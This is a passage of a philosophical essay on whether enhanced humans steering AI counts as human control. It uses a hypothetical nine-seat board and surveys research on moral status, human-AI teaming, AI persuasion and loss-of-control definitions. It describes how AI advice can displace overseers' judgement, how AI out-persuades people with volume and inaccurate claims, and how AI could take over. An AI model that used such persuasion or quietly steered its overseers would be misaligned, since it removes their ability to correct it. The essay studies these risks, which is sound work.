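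*Weak transhumanism* presents moderate enhancement as a path of this kind, reaching radical enhancement without any radical step. It is hard to choose a baseline for the range criterion. If the normal range is that of people alive at the time, it widens as the family advances, and the family never leaves it. If the range is fixed at some date, as in Bostrom's definition, somebody will eventually cross the line without any noticeable difference to her own life. Another sign of radical enhancement, according to *Weak transhumanism*, is that it provokes serious debate about whether the enhanced have a different moral status. But this sign is neither necessary nor sufficient. Someone who could run at 100 miles an hour would be radically enhanced, but nobody would have grounds for thinking that this person mattered more.

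The same problem arises within one lifetime. *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests* (Fabiano, 2024) distinguishes two ways the stages of a person's mental life can be related. Psychological connectedness is the similarity between any two stages, and it falls as people age. Psychological continuity requires only that each stage be closely related to the next. Fabiano uses the example of Methuselah, who lived 969 years in the Bible. At 900 he would have barely resembled himself at 100, but he would still have been the same man because each change was small.

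Slow enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, could still change what a person cares about without any single step looking alarming. After twenty years, a country could find that a board member it had chosen for his kindness was still the same person but no longer had the same concerns. However, Fabiano grants that careful, gradual enhancement might instead leave someone more closely connected to their past self than an ordinary person is, because they would remember more of it.

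A vague boundary can still separate very different things. Nobody can say on which day a child becomes an adult, but a ten-year-old is not one, and the law uses a birthday as the cutoff. A country could likewise set a level of enhancement above which people needed special permission to hold certain offices. The level would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would have to be set before the people above it controlled the decision.

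### Whether enhancement could raise a person's moral status

Deciding that the edited man is human does not settle how he should be treated, or how he may treat others. Philosophers say that a being has moral standing if it matters in its own right, and that it has a higher moral status than another being if it matters more. Most people think that a cat has standing and a rock does not, and that a person has a higher status than a cat. A post-person is a hypothetical being whose capacities give it a higher status than ordinary persons. "Posthuman", as Bostrom uses it, describes what a being can do and leaves open how much it matters.

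Allen Buchanan doubted that post-persons were possible in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He starts from the "moral equality assumption", that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. Buchanan treats this status as a threshold. A being reaches it by being able to reason about what to do and take part in mutual accountability, and doing these things better earns it no further status. If a person's capacity for them increased, he writes, the result would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Hardly anyone believes that cleverer people matter more than others today.

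Buchanan also complains that nobody has explained what a higher threshold would be. He is cautious about what he infers from this, since something may be possible even if people can't imagine it.

David DeGrazia answers him by trying to describe post-persons. In his imagined world of 2145, a population has improved itself by genetic modification over generations. Its members typically speak ten or twelve languages and have excellent memories. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they reach correct moral judgements as reliably under stress as at leisure. They so rarely fail to do what they think is right that they regard such a failure as a psychological disorder. They see unenhanced people as haphazard moral agents, much as people see dogs.

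A defender of Buchanan will say that unenhanced people, unlike dogs, can still answer for their conduct. DeGrazia replies that a trained dog can answer for a little of its conduct, because its owner can reasonably expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. If a dog's slight accountability doesn't make it equal to people, then people's modest accountability might not make them equal to post-persons. He concludes that post-persons would have about as much reason to consider themselves above us as we have to consider ourselves above animals. He takes this as a reason to doubt the whole ranking, and tentatively prefers the view that all sentient beings have the same status, though differences in their interests justify some differences in treatment.

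Buchanan was not persuaded by DeGrazia. He objects that if greater accountability always meant higher status, there would be as many statuses as degrees of accountability, including among people alive now. If there is instead a second threshold above us, he thinks DeGrazia should say where it is. Buchanan also thinks we can judge more confidently whether a being responds to reasons at all than whether it does so well enough to matter more. This is a strong reply, because the moral difference between reasoning with someone and merely managing them is easy to see, and nobody has described a comparable difference among beings who can all be reasoned with.

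Agar accepts that we cannot describe it and argues that we should expect not to. If a higher status depends on a kind of reasoning, then anyone who properly understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. His case that higher statuses exist anyway has several parts:

1. The equality of all persons alive today does not show that personhood is the highest threshold. Agar uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between a strong threshold, above which no improvement in ability changes a being's status, and a weak one, above which moderate improvements change nothing but very large ones might. A language school puts students of varying ability in the same intermediate class and still has an advanced class. Both kinds of threshold fit the equality we observe, since all unenhanced people fall within a fairly narrow range.
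2. Persons are not absolutely inviolable. Many people think it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a town. The philosopher Jeff McMahan infers that inviolability comes in degrees, so post-persons could have more of it than we do.
3. There is no upper limit to practical reasoning, just as there is none to mathematics.
4. We already recognise three statuses, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons. It would be surprising if the unlimited space above us contained no others.

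Agar calls the induction moderately strong and compares it with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from one case while he has three. The comparison makes his argument look stronger than it is, because his three statuses are judgements made by people, who put themselves at the top, and not independent observations of how morality is arranged. Also, even if an ability can grow without limit, there can be a last threshold beyond which more of it brings no higher status. An adult who understands what a contract is can sign one, and a Nobel laureate has no greater power to sign. The equality of persons may work the same way, and Agar's induction does not rule this out.

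Agar also advises unenhanced people to defer to the sincere judgement of cognitively superior beings about who has which status. He compares this to accepting from better mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But mathematicians gain nothing if he believes them, and others can check the proof. Enhanced people judging their own importance would have a stake in the answer, even if they were sincere. On the nine-seat board, following Agar's advice would mean accepting six members' judgement of how much they themselves matter.

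Two later writers disagree about whether enhanced people would have a higher or lower moral status than the rest of us. Terrill argues that anyone who ranks persons above animals out of respect for their reasoning must rank post-persons higher still. If full status is the highest there is, he says, ordinary people would then drop to the partial status that animals have now. But he defines post-persons as beings with a higher status than ours, so he has already assumed that enhanced people could outrank others. Gray argues that status depends on vulnerability, and that radically enhanced people would count for less because they could control their own moods and pain and so would be less vulnerable. By the same reasoning, it seems that someone born unable to feel pain would matter less than other people, which few would accept.

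### Whether creating post-persons would wrong everyone else

Agar's second claim is that we should not create post-persons, even though they are possible. He assumes that they would treat unenhanced people exactly as morality requires, and thinks the result would still be bad for the unenhanced.

Agar begins with supreme emergencies, the rare cases in which people accept sacrificing a few to prevent a disaster to many. He then asks about supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit. Medical researchers may not kill a person to find a cure, however valuable, but they do kill monkeys. Persons may have this protection because they are capable of practical reason, in which case they would keep it whoever else existed. Or they may have it because they have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose it when post-persons arrived. Agar prefers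 the second explanation because wherever we now recognise a difference in status, we allow those with lower status to be sacrificed for those with higher status, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys for human benefit.

Agar doubts that the unenhanced would receive much in return. Rhesus monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, yet no doctor would put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment. Since nobody is obliged to create post-persons, he concludes that we should avoid their claims on us by not creating them. Someone who accepts Buchanan's strong threshold will prefer the explanation from practical reason, so this part of Agar's case depends on the strength of his induction.

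Douglas agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but disagrees that creating them would be wrong. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he points out that monkeys are worse off for sharing a world with people largely because people mistreat them. Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone, so the proper comparison is with a world in which people treated animals only as morality allows. It isn't clear that animals would be worse off in that world than in one without people.

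Even if the unenhanced did lose overall, Douglas thinks the gain to others might outweigh their loss. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but the people would often have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not obvious that the observer should refuse. Existing people who were enhanced would also benefit from becoming harder to sacrifice.

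Douglas used a related idea against Buchanan in an earlier paper. He argued that Buchanan fails to dispose of the worry that enhancement could leave ordinary people less protected from permissible harm, and he proposed a different answer to it. This protection is already unequal, since persons have much more of it than animals. Enhancement might reduce the protection of those left behind without making the overall distribution any worse, because others would gain protection. His answer depends a good deal on how many people gain. In the country with the nine-seat board, 200,000 people would be enhanced and 9.8 million would not. If we simply add up gains and losses, each enhanced person would have to gain 49 times as much protection as each unenhanced person lost for the total to stay the same. People who care more about the worst off than about the total would require an even larger gain.

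Fabiano objects to weighing the matter only from an impartial standpoint, because people alive now have their own reasons to avoid an outcome that would make their lives worse, even if the world as a whole would gain. He also doubts that high status makes anyone behave well, since people have a higher status than animals and still wrongly harm them on a large scale. The second objection matters more for judging control, because a country deciding whom to trust with AI cannot assume, as Agar does for the sake of argument, that those people will never abuse their power.

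Sandler reaches the milder conclusion that the arrival of enhanced people does not change the moral status of unenhanced people whose capacities and relationships stay the same. One commenter replied that if most chickens acquired the capacities of chimpanzees, the remaining ordinary chickens would keep their status but would still come last when food was short. Sandler accepted the point and compared it to population growth, which can reduce everyone's fair share without wronging anybody. But he drew the line at deliberately creating a situation in which some must be sacrificed for others.

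### Belonging to humanity and counting equally

Whether someone is human and whether they have higher moral status are separate questions. A genetically edited man can be as human as anyone by descent and still claim, rightly or wrongly, that he matters more. Many unenhanced aristocrats and slaveholders believed that their lives counted for more than those of the people they ruled, who belonged to the same species. The countries they governed were under human control, but that did little for the serfs and slaves.

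If Buchanan's argument is correct, enhanced people would be wrong to claim a higher moral status than others, but they could still make that claim and act on it. Even if they accepted his argument, they could leave others with very little, because he allows that beings of equal status may have different rights. Gray summarises Buchanan's card-game analogy, in which people playing Bridge may reasonably leave out those who can manage only Go Fish, a children's game, and so could not take part in any meaningful way. Buchanan worries that highly enhanced people might run society as a game of Bridge.

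Douglas applies the same thought to politics. Most people think it acceptable to exclude children from voting, and to have institutions too complex for some adults with cognitive disabilities to take part in. Beings capable of far more sophisticated cooperation might therefore seem entitled to introduce political arrangements that the rest of us could not join. He calls this one way enhancement could make ordinary people more liable to permissible harm. The argument needs a very large difference in ability, and whether superior ability could ever justify such rule is a separate question. Douglas notes that the difficulty would remain even if we gave up the idea of levels of status, as DeGrazia suggests, because enhanced people might still have stronger interests than everyone else, and so stronger claims to political influence.

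For the nine-seat board, the best test of whether members are human combines descent with personhood. Each member must be a person, born of human parents and able to answer for what they do. Descent excludes AI systems, and neither condition requires anyone to measure how much enhancement is too much. All six enhanced members pass, whatever method they used. Under the range criterion, a board with six members like the edited man would have only three humans, and a judge would have to conclude that humans had lost control of AI. Some signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* might welcome that conclusion, but it would class the edited man with machines because of his ability, and his neighbours should worry instead about how he uses it.

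So the board is human. A judge still has to ask whether the enhanced members treat other people as their equals, and whether those people can understand the board's reasons well enough to object. If the members gained 7 IQ points or take a stimulant, other people can understand their reasons, and the only danger is that the members or their supporters exaggerate the difference. With six members like the edited man, unenhanced people might have to accept both the reasons and the claim of superiority on trust.

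Suppose the board's AI distributes 150,000 doses of a scarce medicine that all 10 million adults need equally. A lottery would give about 3,000 doses to enhanced people and 147,000 to everyone else. The six enhanced members believe their group has a higher moral status, so they propose that the AI serve enhanced people first. The motion passes by six votes to three. Humans have made the decision and the AI carries it out faithfully, but none of the 9.8 million unenhanced adults receives any medicine.

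## Whether the enhanced people or the machines do the steering

Six enhanced members can be fully human and still have no influence over what the AI does. In the vote on the scarce medicine, the members chose a plan and the AI carried it out. If the AI had instead proposed the plan, and the members had approved it because they had no basis for doing anything else, the minutes might have looked the same.

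### Three checks on who decides

To find out who is steering, a judge can ask these questions about the members:

1. Understanding: can they follow what the AI proposes well enough to predict its main effects and explain them without the AI's help?
2. Refusal: can they reject the proposal, or reverse it later, at a cost the country could bear?
3. Independence: would they have reached the same decision if the AI had recommended the opposite on the same facts?

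The arrangement fails if any answer is no. Members who understand a plan are only watching if they cannot stop it, and without understanding it they have no reason to veto one proposal rather than another.

Independence needs more care, because good advice ought to change people's minds. A patient who agrees to an operation would probably have declined it if the surgeon had advised against it. She still decides, because she chose the aim of getting well and could have asked another surgeon. A board can defer to the AI in the same way about which of two power grids would fail less often. But steering means setting the AI's goals and limits, and deferring to the AI about those is a problem. Suppose the members would give medicine to the oldest patients first if the AI recommended that, and to the youngest first if it recommended that instead. Then the AI has settled a question of value, and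 the members' vote has made no difference.

### Yampolskiy's argument that the person becomes the bottleneck

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that joining people to AI would not help them keep up with it for long. He distinguishes kinds of control by imagining a passenger in a self-driving car. Under explicit control, when the passenger tells the car to stop, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and takes the passenger to the gym because it has concluded that a workout would do them good, so the AI is in control, however kind its motives.

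Yampolskiy then considers a hybrid, a person and an AI combined into a single entity. At first the person gains, because the AI adds narrow skills to a human mind. But as the AI improves and the brain does not, the brain limits what the pair can do. He argues that the human part eventually drops out, either explicitly, if someone removes the person from the decision, or implicitly, if the person stays in place but no longer contributes anything.

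In a footnote, Yampolskiy allows that genetic enhancement might solve the problem by improving the brain too, but says that the result would be "essentially a different species of Homo". That is too quick, since even a heavily edited person would belong to the same species as their neighbours. A better objection is that editing would raise a person's ability once, before birth, while AI would go on improving throughout their childhood and career. An edited brain would therefore also be a constant in Yampolskiy's argument, though a higher one.

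Some evidence suggests that people already hold back stronger machines. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises how the results depended on which of the two was better. Working together improved on the person's result by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but reduced the AI's result by 0.54 when the AI was better.

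Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, which varied widely, and the checks of the automated process were small. Still, it agrees with the earlier review, which shares almost no studies with the new one. In a 2024 trial, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

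Hospitals, companies and governments that care mainly about results would have a reason to remove the person in such cases, which supports Yampolskiy's prediction about pressure. But these experiments covered only tasks with a correct or better answer that the researchers could score, so they do not show that the person has nothing to offer on questions without such a score, such as who should receive medicine first. A passenger who drives far worse than the car can still choose the destination, and a country could accept slower or poorer decisions in order to make them itself.

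Yampolskiy could reply that the passenger needs some idea of what a destination is like to choose it, and may have to rely on the car for that too. If the AI describes every option and predicts every consequence, it can influence the choice of goals even if it has no vote. His argument is therefore strongest where the members fail the understanding check and can't assess the options for themselves.

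### When a tool counts as part of the mind

The opposing view is that the person and the tool are not separate. According to the extended-mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, an object outside the head can be part of someone's mind if it plays the right role in their thinking. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes down what he learns in a notebook and consults it as others consult their memory.

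Erler and Müller list three conditions that Clark later gave. The resource must be reliably available and the person must typically use it, the person must more or less automatically accept what it provides, and the information must be easy to reach when needed. Erler and Müller imagine a man named Theodore who carries an AI moral adviser on his phone and always takes its advice without hesitation. If the extended-mind thesis is right, Theodore reasons about ethics whenever the adviser does. Erler and Müller call the thesis controversial and think a better defence of such advisers is that users can weigh the advice and override it.

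The two views have very different implications for an implant run by an AI model. Suppose one of the six members has one, and the model analyses each proposal and gives her a conclusion. On Yampolskiy's view, whether she steers depends on the model's current version. She might pass all the checks in the year of her surgery and fail them after five software updates, although nothing in her brain had changed. On the extended-mind thesis, the model's analysis is her own, so she understands whatever the model understands, and her vote is hers.

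But accepting the thesis would not reassure the rest of the country. Clark's condition of automatic acceptance is close to the opposite of the independence check, because the more completely Theodore's adviser becomes part of his mind, the less likely he is to notice when it is wrong. Unlike the notebook, which contains what its owner decided to write in it, an AI model produces conclusions that its user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers discussed a further condition, that the person must have consciously endorsed the information in the past, but they were unsure whether it was essential. An AI model's new advice would not meet that condition.

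If, as the thesis holds, the model is part of the member's mind, the company that updates the model can change how she thinks between one meeting and the next. Erler and Müller warn that hackers might take over the signals that an implant sends to the brain. And if the implant runs on the same AI that the board is supposed to steer, the AI would be helping to steer itself. Under the thesis, the board's decision would then be human only because the machine counts as part of a human being. That may be a reasonable way to describe her mind, but people who ask for human control want something other than the AI to have the final say over the AI.

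### Whether abler people keep their own judgement

Supporters of enhancement could accept these points about implants and still hope that cleverer people would resist bad advice. No study has tested this with enhanced people. The available studies compare unenhanced people who differ in ability or expertise.

The most relevant experiments are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions that tempt people toward a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave right or wrong answers. This is nearly an experimental version of the independence check. Participants with access consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower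 when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback weakened this pattern but did not remove it.

People with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers uncritically. So were people with a lower need for cognition, or liking for effortful thinking. This is the best evidence that enhancement might help, but it is only a correlation, and an intervention that raised reasoning ability might leave a person's liking for effort unchanged. An able person could also check the chatbot's answers alone in a minute or two, which would not be true of a superintelligence's plan.

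Being able to check the answer seems to matter a great deal. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five science, logic and probability questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the AI was right about all of the first four questions for some participants and wrong about all four for others. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure about. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind in 203 of these final conversations.

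| AI's record on the first four questions | Participants who learned the correct answers | Participants who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People learned to distrust an AI that had misled them if they received feedback. Otherwise, they trusted it about as much as one that had always been right, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Across the experiments, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted the misleading AI best, but expertise in the subject made no detectable difference.

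Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance researchers, who would then have to work without feedback. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback could not tell good advisers from bad. The researchers' extra intelligence would have to replace the feedback entirely, and no experiment has shown that it can.

Expertise may bring a different weakness, a tendency to reject correct advice from AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices when both made teaching decisions with an AI's help. The novices tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong, but because it was usually right, they were more accurate overall than the experienced tutors, who sometimes rejected correct advice. In most conditions, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, which was right about 80% of the time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews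 similar findings that experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more likely to follow wrong advice.

Experts are more independent, but partly because they are stubborn. The useful skill for steering is telling good advice from bad, and experts do seem to have some advantage at this. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes skilled players of a competitive question-answering game who worked with an AI and could choose when to rely on it. They failed to use good AI answers on 3.9% of opportunities, and the AI misled them on 1.7%. The gap between how much players trusted the AI and how much trust it deserved was 8% for the stronger players and 22% for the weaker ones. The players also improved over seven rounds, but quiz players find out quickly whether an answer was right.

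Members of a board also have to persuade one another. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which AI systems and people competed to persuade 6,923 online participants, mostly about British policy. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, including four world champions. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. Knowing more about the issue gave participants little protection, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among more knowledgeable participants and 7.0 among less knowledgeable ones. The experts in these experiments were the persuaders, so the results do not show that experts are easy to persuade.

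Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage mainly to volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. When the researchers surveyed some people again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. But a board usually votes soon after its briefing, when the effect is largest. If volume persuades people, an implant that delivered an AI's arguments faster than anyone can read might make the problem worse, though nobody has tested this.

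### The nine-seat board under the three checks

Enhancement has no direct effect on the refusal check. The six enhanced members can reject any proposal by simple majority, and so could six unenhanced members. Whether a rejection works depends on how well the country can manage without the AI. If the AI runs the hospitals and the electricity supply and nobody else still knows how, voting to stop it could cause a disaster, and the members might approve plans they disliked to avoid one. Even experts can lose their skills. Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who had repeatedly relied on AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. A vote also cannot reverse some decisions, such as one that has already sent 150,000 doses of medicine to the wrong patients.

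The other checks depend partly on the method of enhancement. Members who take stimulants might concentrate longer on a briefing, but the trial with the knapsack problem gives no reason to expect better judgement. Members from selected embryos, with about 7 extra IQ points, might understand slightly more and defer slightly less. Neither group would differ enough from the three unenhanced members to change the verdict, so the nine members could not understand the AI's proposals if nine ordinary people could not.

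Counting approvals would not show whether the members were exercising judgement. Suppose the AI makes 200 proposals in a year, and 20 of them later turn out to be harmful. A careful board approves 176 of the 180 sound proposals and 4 of the harmful ones. A careless board approves the same 176 and all 20 harmful ones. Their approval rates, 90% and 98%, look similar from outside, but the careful board stopped 16 harmful proposals and the careless one stopped none. The comparison also comes too late if one of the 20 is catastrophic.

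A board whose six enhanced members have AI implants would be the most likely to fail. The members might explain their votes very well with the implants on, but be unable to explain or defend them with the implants off. A supporter of the extended-mind thesis could object that this comparison is unfair, because switching off an implant is like removing part of the member's brain. It may be unfair as a judgement of a member's intelligence, but it does show how much of the decision came from the machine.

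If all six implants use the same model, the number of members also offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose the three unenhanced members oppose a bad plan, so it needs five of the six enhanced votes. Suppose also, for illustration, that the AI sways each enhanced member 48% of the time, the rate at which a consistently wrong AI changed people's minds in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. The plan would pass about 9% of the time if the six were swayed independently, but 48% of the time if the shared model swayed either all of them or none.

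Six members like the heavily edited man have the best chance of passing. They might understand proposals that nobody else could, and find errors in them without an AI's help. But they would have to keep doing so as the AI improved. The other three members could not easily tell when they had stopped, because an edited member who had worked through a proposal would sound the same to them as one who was repeating the AI's explanation.

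## Whether control by a few people is control by humanity

Suppose the six enhanced members of the nine-seat board really do steer the AI, in that they understand its proposals, can refuse them, and choose its goals themselves. Five votes make a majority, so five people can decide the purpose of the most capable AI in a country of 10 million adults. No machine has taken over, but whether humanity is in control depends on which humans the standard requires to have control.

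### Four readings of the standard

A judge could take the requirement that humans keep the final say to mean any of the following:

1. No AI has the final say.
2. Some humans have the final say.
3. Humanity has the final say through an open procedure. Every adult can take part on equal terms in choosing and dismissing the people who steer the AI.
4. Every adult keeps a real share of the final say. Besides an open procedure, people have the information and freedom they need to use it, and they keep control of the main choices in their own lives.

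An arrangement that meets one of these readings also meets every weaker one above it.

Official definitions of "loss of control" come closest to the no-AI reading. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* refers to AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control". The 2026 edition describes the danger in much the same way, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is narrower, covering only whether an AI system's developers can still reliably predict and steer it. A dictator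 whose engineers kept his AI fully obedient would not have lost control under any of these definitions.

These narrow definitions are useful because engineers can look for a machine that has stopped obeying, and governments that disagree about democracy can all agree that they do not want one. But the definitions leave out what obedient machines might do to people on someone's behalf. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no consensus among the many definitions they compared. They excluded the wider disempowerment of people from their study because they thought it too uncertain.

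The some-humans reading is stronger because a world without an AI ruler may have no human ruler either. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions the possibility that widespread use of AI makes the world so complex that people can no longer understand it or meaningfully shape what happens. No one would then be in control, even if no AI had seized power. Someone who wants the future to follow from human choices therefore has a reason to insist that people actually make those choices.

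Counting control by a few people as control by humanity permits terrible things. The LessWrong user KH argues in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* that humanity should spend at least the next century improving its own abilities instead of building AI smarter than people. KH imagines enhanced people founding a state under a huge dome and making the rest of the planet uninhabitable, so that everyone else dies. KH calls this "a very bad thing for them to do" but thinks it matters that it would "still be a human future". KH expects that the survivors would probably have values fairly close to ours and would carry on human science, art and politics. That may be a reason to prefer their future to one without any people, but it does not show that humanity was in control, since most of humanity would have died against its will.

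The open-procedure reading takes "humanity" more literally. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity differs from a company or a government because it has no central authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and copy one another. They conclude that humanity's control is its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. One of their examples is the ozone layer, which began to recover after people noticed it was thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible.

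This account allows a small board, as long as other people can change the board's goals. When thousands of institutions shape the future, people can often change its direction without a formal procedure, by founding a rival institution or moving to another country. If nine people set the goals of an AI that does most of the important work, a formal procedure may be the only way to change them.

One objection is that most people have no such procedure now. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Under the open-procedure reading, humanity has therefore never been fully in control. But the profile also notes that power is still fairly spread out, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income. Today's unelected rulers have rivals who limit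 what they can do, but the sole controllers of the most capable AI might have none.

The number of people the AI affects also matters. If the board's AI affected the whole world, even a perfect election among the country's 10 million adults would leave out more than 99% of those affected. This complication doesn't arise if the AI affects only the country's own people.

A procedure can be open to everyone and still achieve nothing, which is the reason for going further, to a real share of control for every adult. Chin and colleagues describe voting as the way people keep a government's goals in line with their own. They add that a government can reverse this by restricting what people may say, and that AI could help it do so. A country might hold elections on schedule while its voters have no idea what the board is doing.

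A reasonable test of whether people have a real share of control is whether the board's decisions would change if a large number of them changed their minds. Requiring each person to have a decisive vote would be too strict, because one vote in 10 million almost never changes a result. Few existing democracies would meet even the weaker test on every question.

### What people lose when other people rule them

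Bales distinguishes several ways of losing power. He writes about rule by AI systems, but he mentions that a group of humans might use AI to disempower everybody else, and most of his distinctions apply to that case too.

One person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they otherwise wouldn't. This is not always bad. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power over others. He doesn't commit to a full account of legitimacy, but suggests that one relevant question is whether the powerful could act against the interests of the people under them, or without responding to those interests.

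The 9.8 million unenhanced adults would be like the players if they had agreed to the board and could replace it. If they can't replace it, the board dominates them. It has the votes to deny them all a scarce medicine, even in years when it distributes the medicine fairly. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that having such power is enough for domination. Others might say that people lose something only when somebody uses the power.

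Power to do things is a person's capacity to act, and Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a good life. Unlike power over others, it can grow for everyone at once. When one person dominates, someone else always has less power, but a researcher who cures cancer can gain wealth while giving patients more power to live as they choose. The board's AI could likewise increase people's power to do things by making everyone healthier and richer, while the board's power over them stayed the same. Rising living standards would therefore not show that people were in control. The board could also use its position to take people's homes or income. Bales calls this loss of the means to build a decent life incapacitation.

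His third term, "disenfranchisement", describes the human species losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He says it would rule out even influence through "the dictatorial whims of a single human". So a dictator's rule does not count as disenfranchisement in his sense, and avoiding disenfranchisement amounts to passing the some-humans reading. We can also ask whether a group within the species has lost its influence, and the answer may be quite different, because all 9.8 million unenhanced adults could lose theirs while the species kept its own.

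Bales also describes a future in which AI systems leave Earth to humans and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well and govern themselves, yet have no say in most of what happened. A board could similarly let unenhanced people run their towns' schools and hospitals while it alone decided which technologies the AI would develop. The towns would have the control over daily life that the real-share reading requires, but they would not meet its other requirement.

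In a footnote, Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. The some-humans reading treats the two alike, because in both cases people lose the final say. The stronger readings distinguish them, because the dictator's subjects never had control.

### Replacing the enhanced members with ordinary ones

The board looks unrepresentative as soon as one compares seats with population:

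enhanced: 66.7% of seats ÷ 2% of adults = 33 times their share

unenhanced: 33.3% of seats ÷ 98% of adults = about a third of their share

If seats were proportional to population, enhanced people would have 0.18 of a seat. If the country chose its nine members by lot, there would be an 83% chance that none was enhanced and about a 1 in 200 million chance that six or more were.

These figures rule out chance as an explanation for the board's membership, but they don't show that it is illegitimate. Voters in many countries elect far more lawyers than a lottery would select. Under the open-procedure reading, there would be no ground for complaint if all 10 million adults voted on equal terms and happened to prefer six enhanced candidates, but there would be if a law reserved six seats for the enhanced minority.

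The number of seats a group holds can also be a poor guide to its power. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional government council with nine seats, three of them held by a company called Apex, which also provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, AI systems belonging to Apex and one other firm draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The firms' executives could seize control of the council outright, but they don't need to, because Apex's three seats are enough. The three unenhanced members of the nine-seat board hold as many seats as Apex but can't pass anything alone.

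Nobody in that story is enhanced, so it is close to a substitution test, which replaces the enhanced controllers with equally few unenhanced ones to see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the six board members were instead unenhanced oligarchs, drawn from a circle of 200,000 wealthy relatives and business partners. They took their seats in the same way, nobody could dismiss them, and they voted to give the scarce medicine to their own circle first. The other 9.8 million adults would get none, as before. This board would pass the no-AI and some-humans readings and fail the two stronger ones, just like the enhanced board, so the members' enhancement cannot be the reason for failure.

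Control by the enhanced board fails to be control by humanity because a few people hold power that the rest cannot take back. The same objection applies to a company's directors or a junta in the same position. The board's small size isn't quite the reason, since nine people elected by the public would be just as few.

But the test can give a different result under the weaker readings. If the AI's proposals were so complex that only people like the heavily edited man could assess them, six ordinary oligarchs would merely approve what the machine recommended. Replacing the edited members would then leave a board that no longer steered the AI. Enhancement would therefore help the country pass the no-AI and some-humans readings, as its supporters hope, but would bring it no closer to passing the two stronger ones.

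### What enhancement might add

The substitution test compares two boards at one moment, and enhancement may matter more over time. An oligarch can leave his children money and connections, but they may lack his ability. If enhanced rulers could also pass on their ability, their families might keep power for longer. Only genetic enhancements could be inherited, and the small advantage from embryo selection would soon fade unless the family kept selecting.

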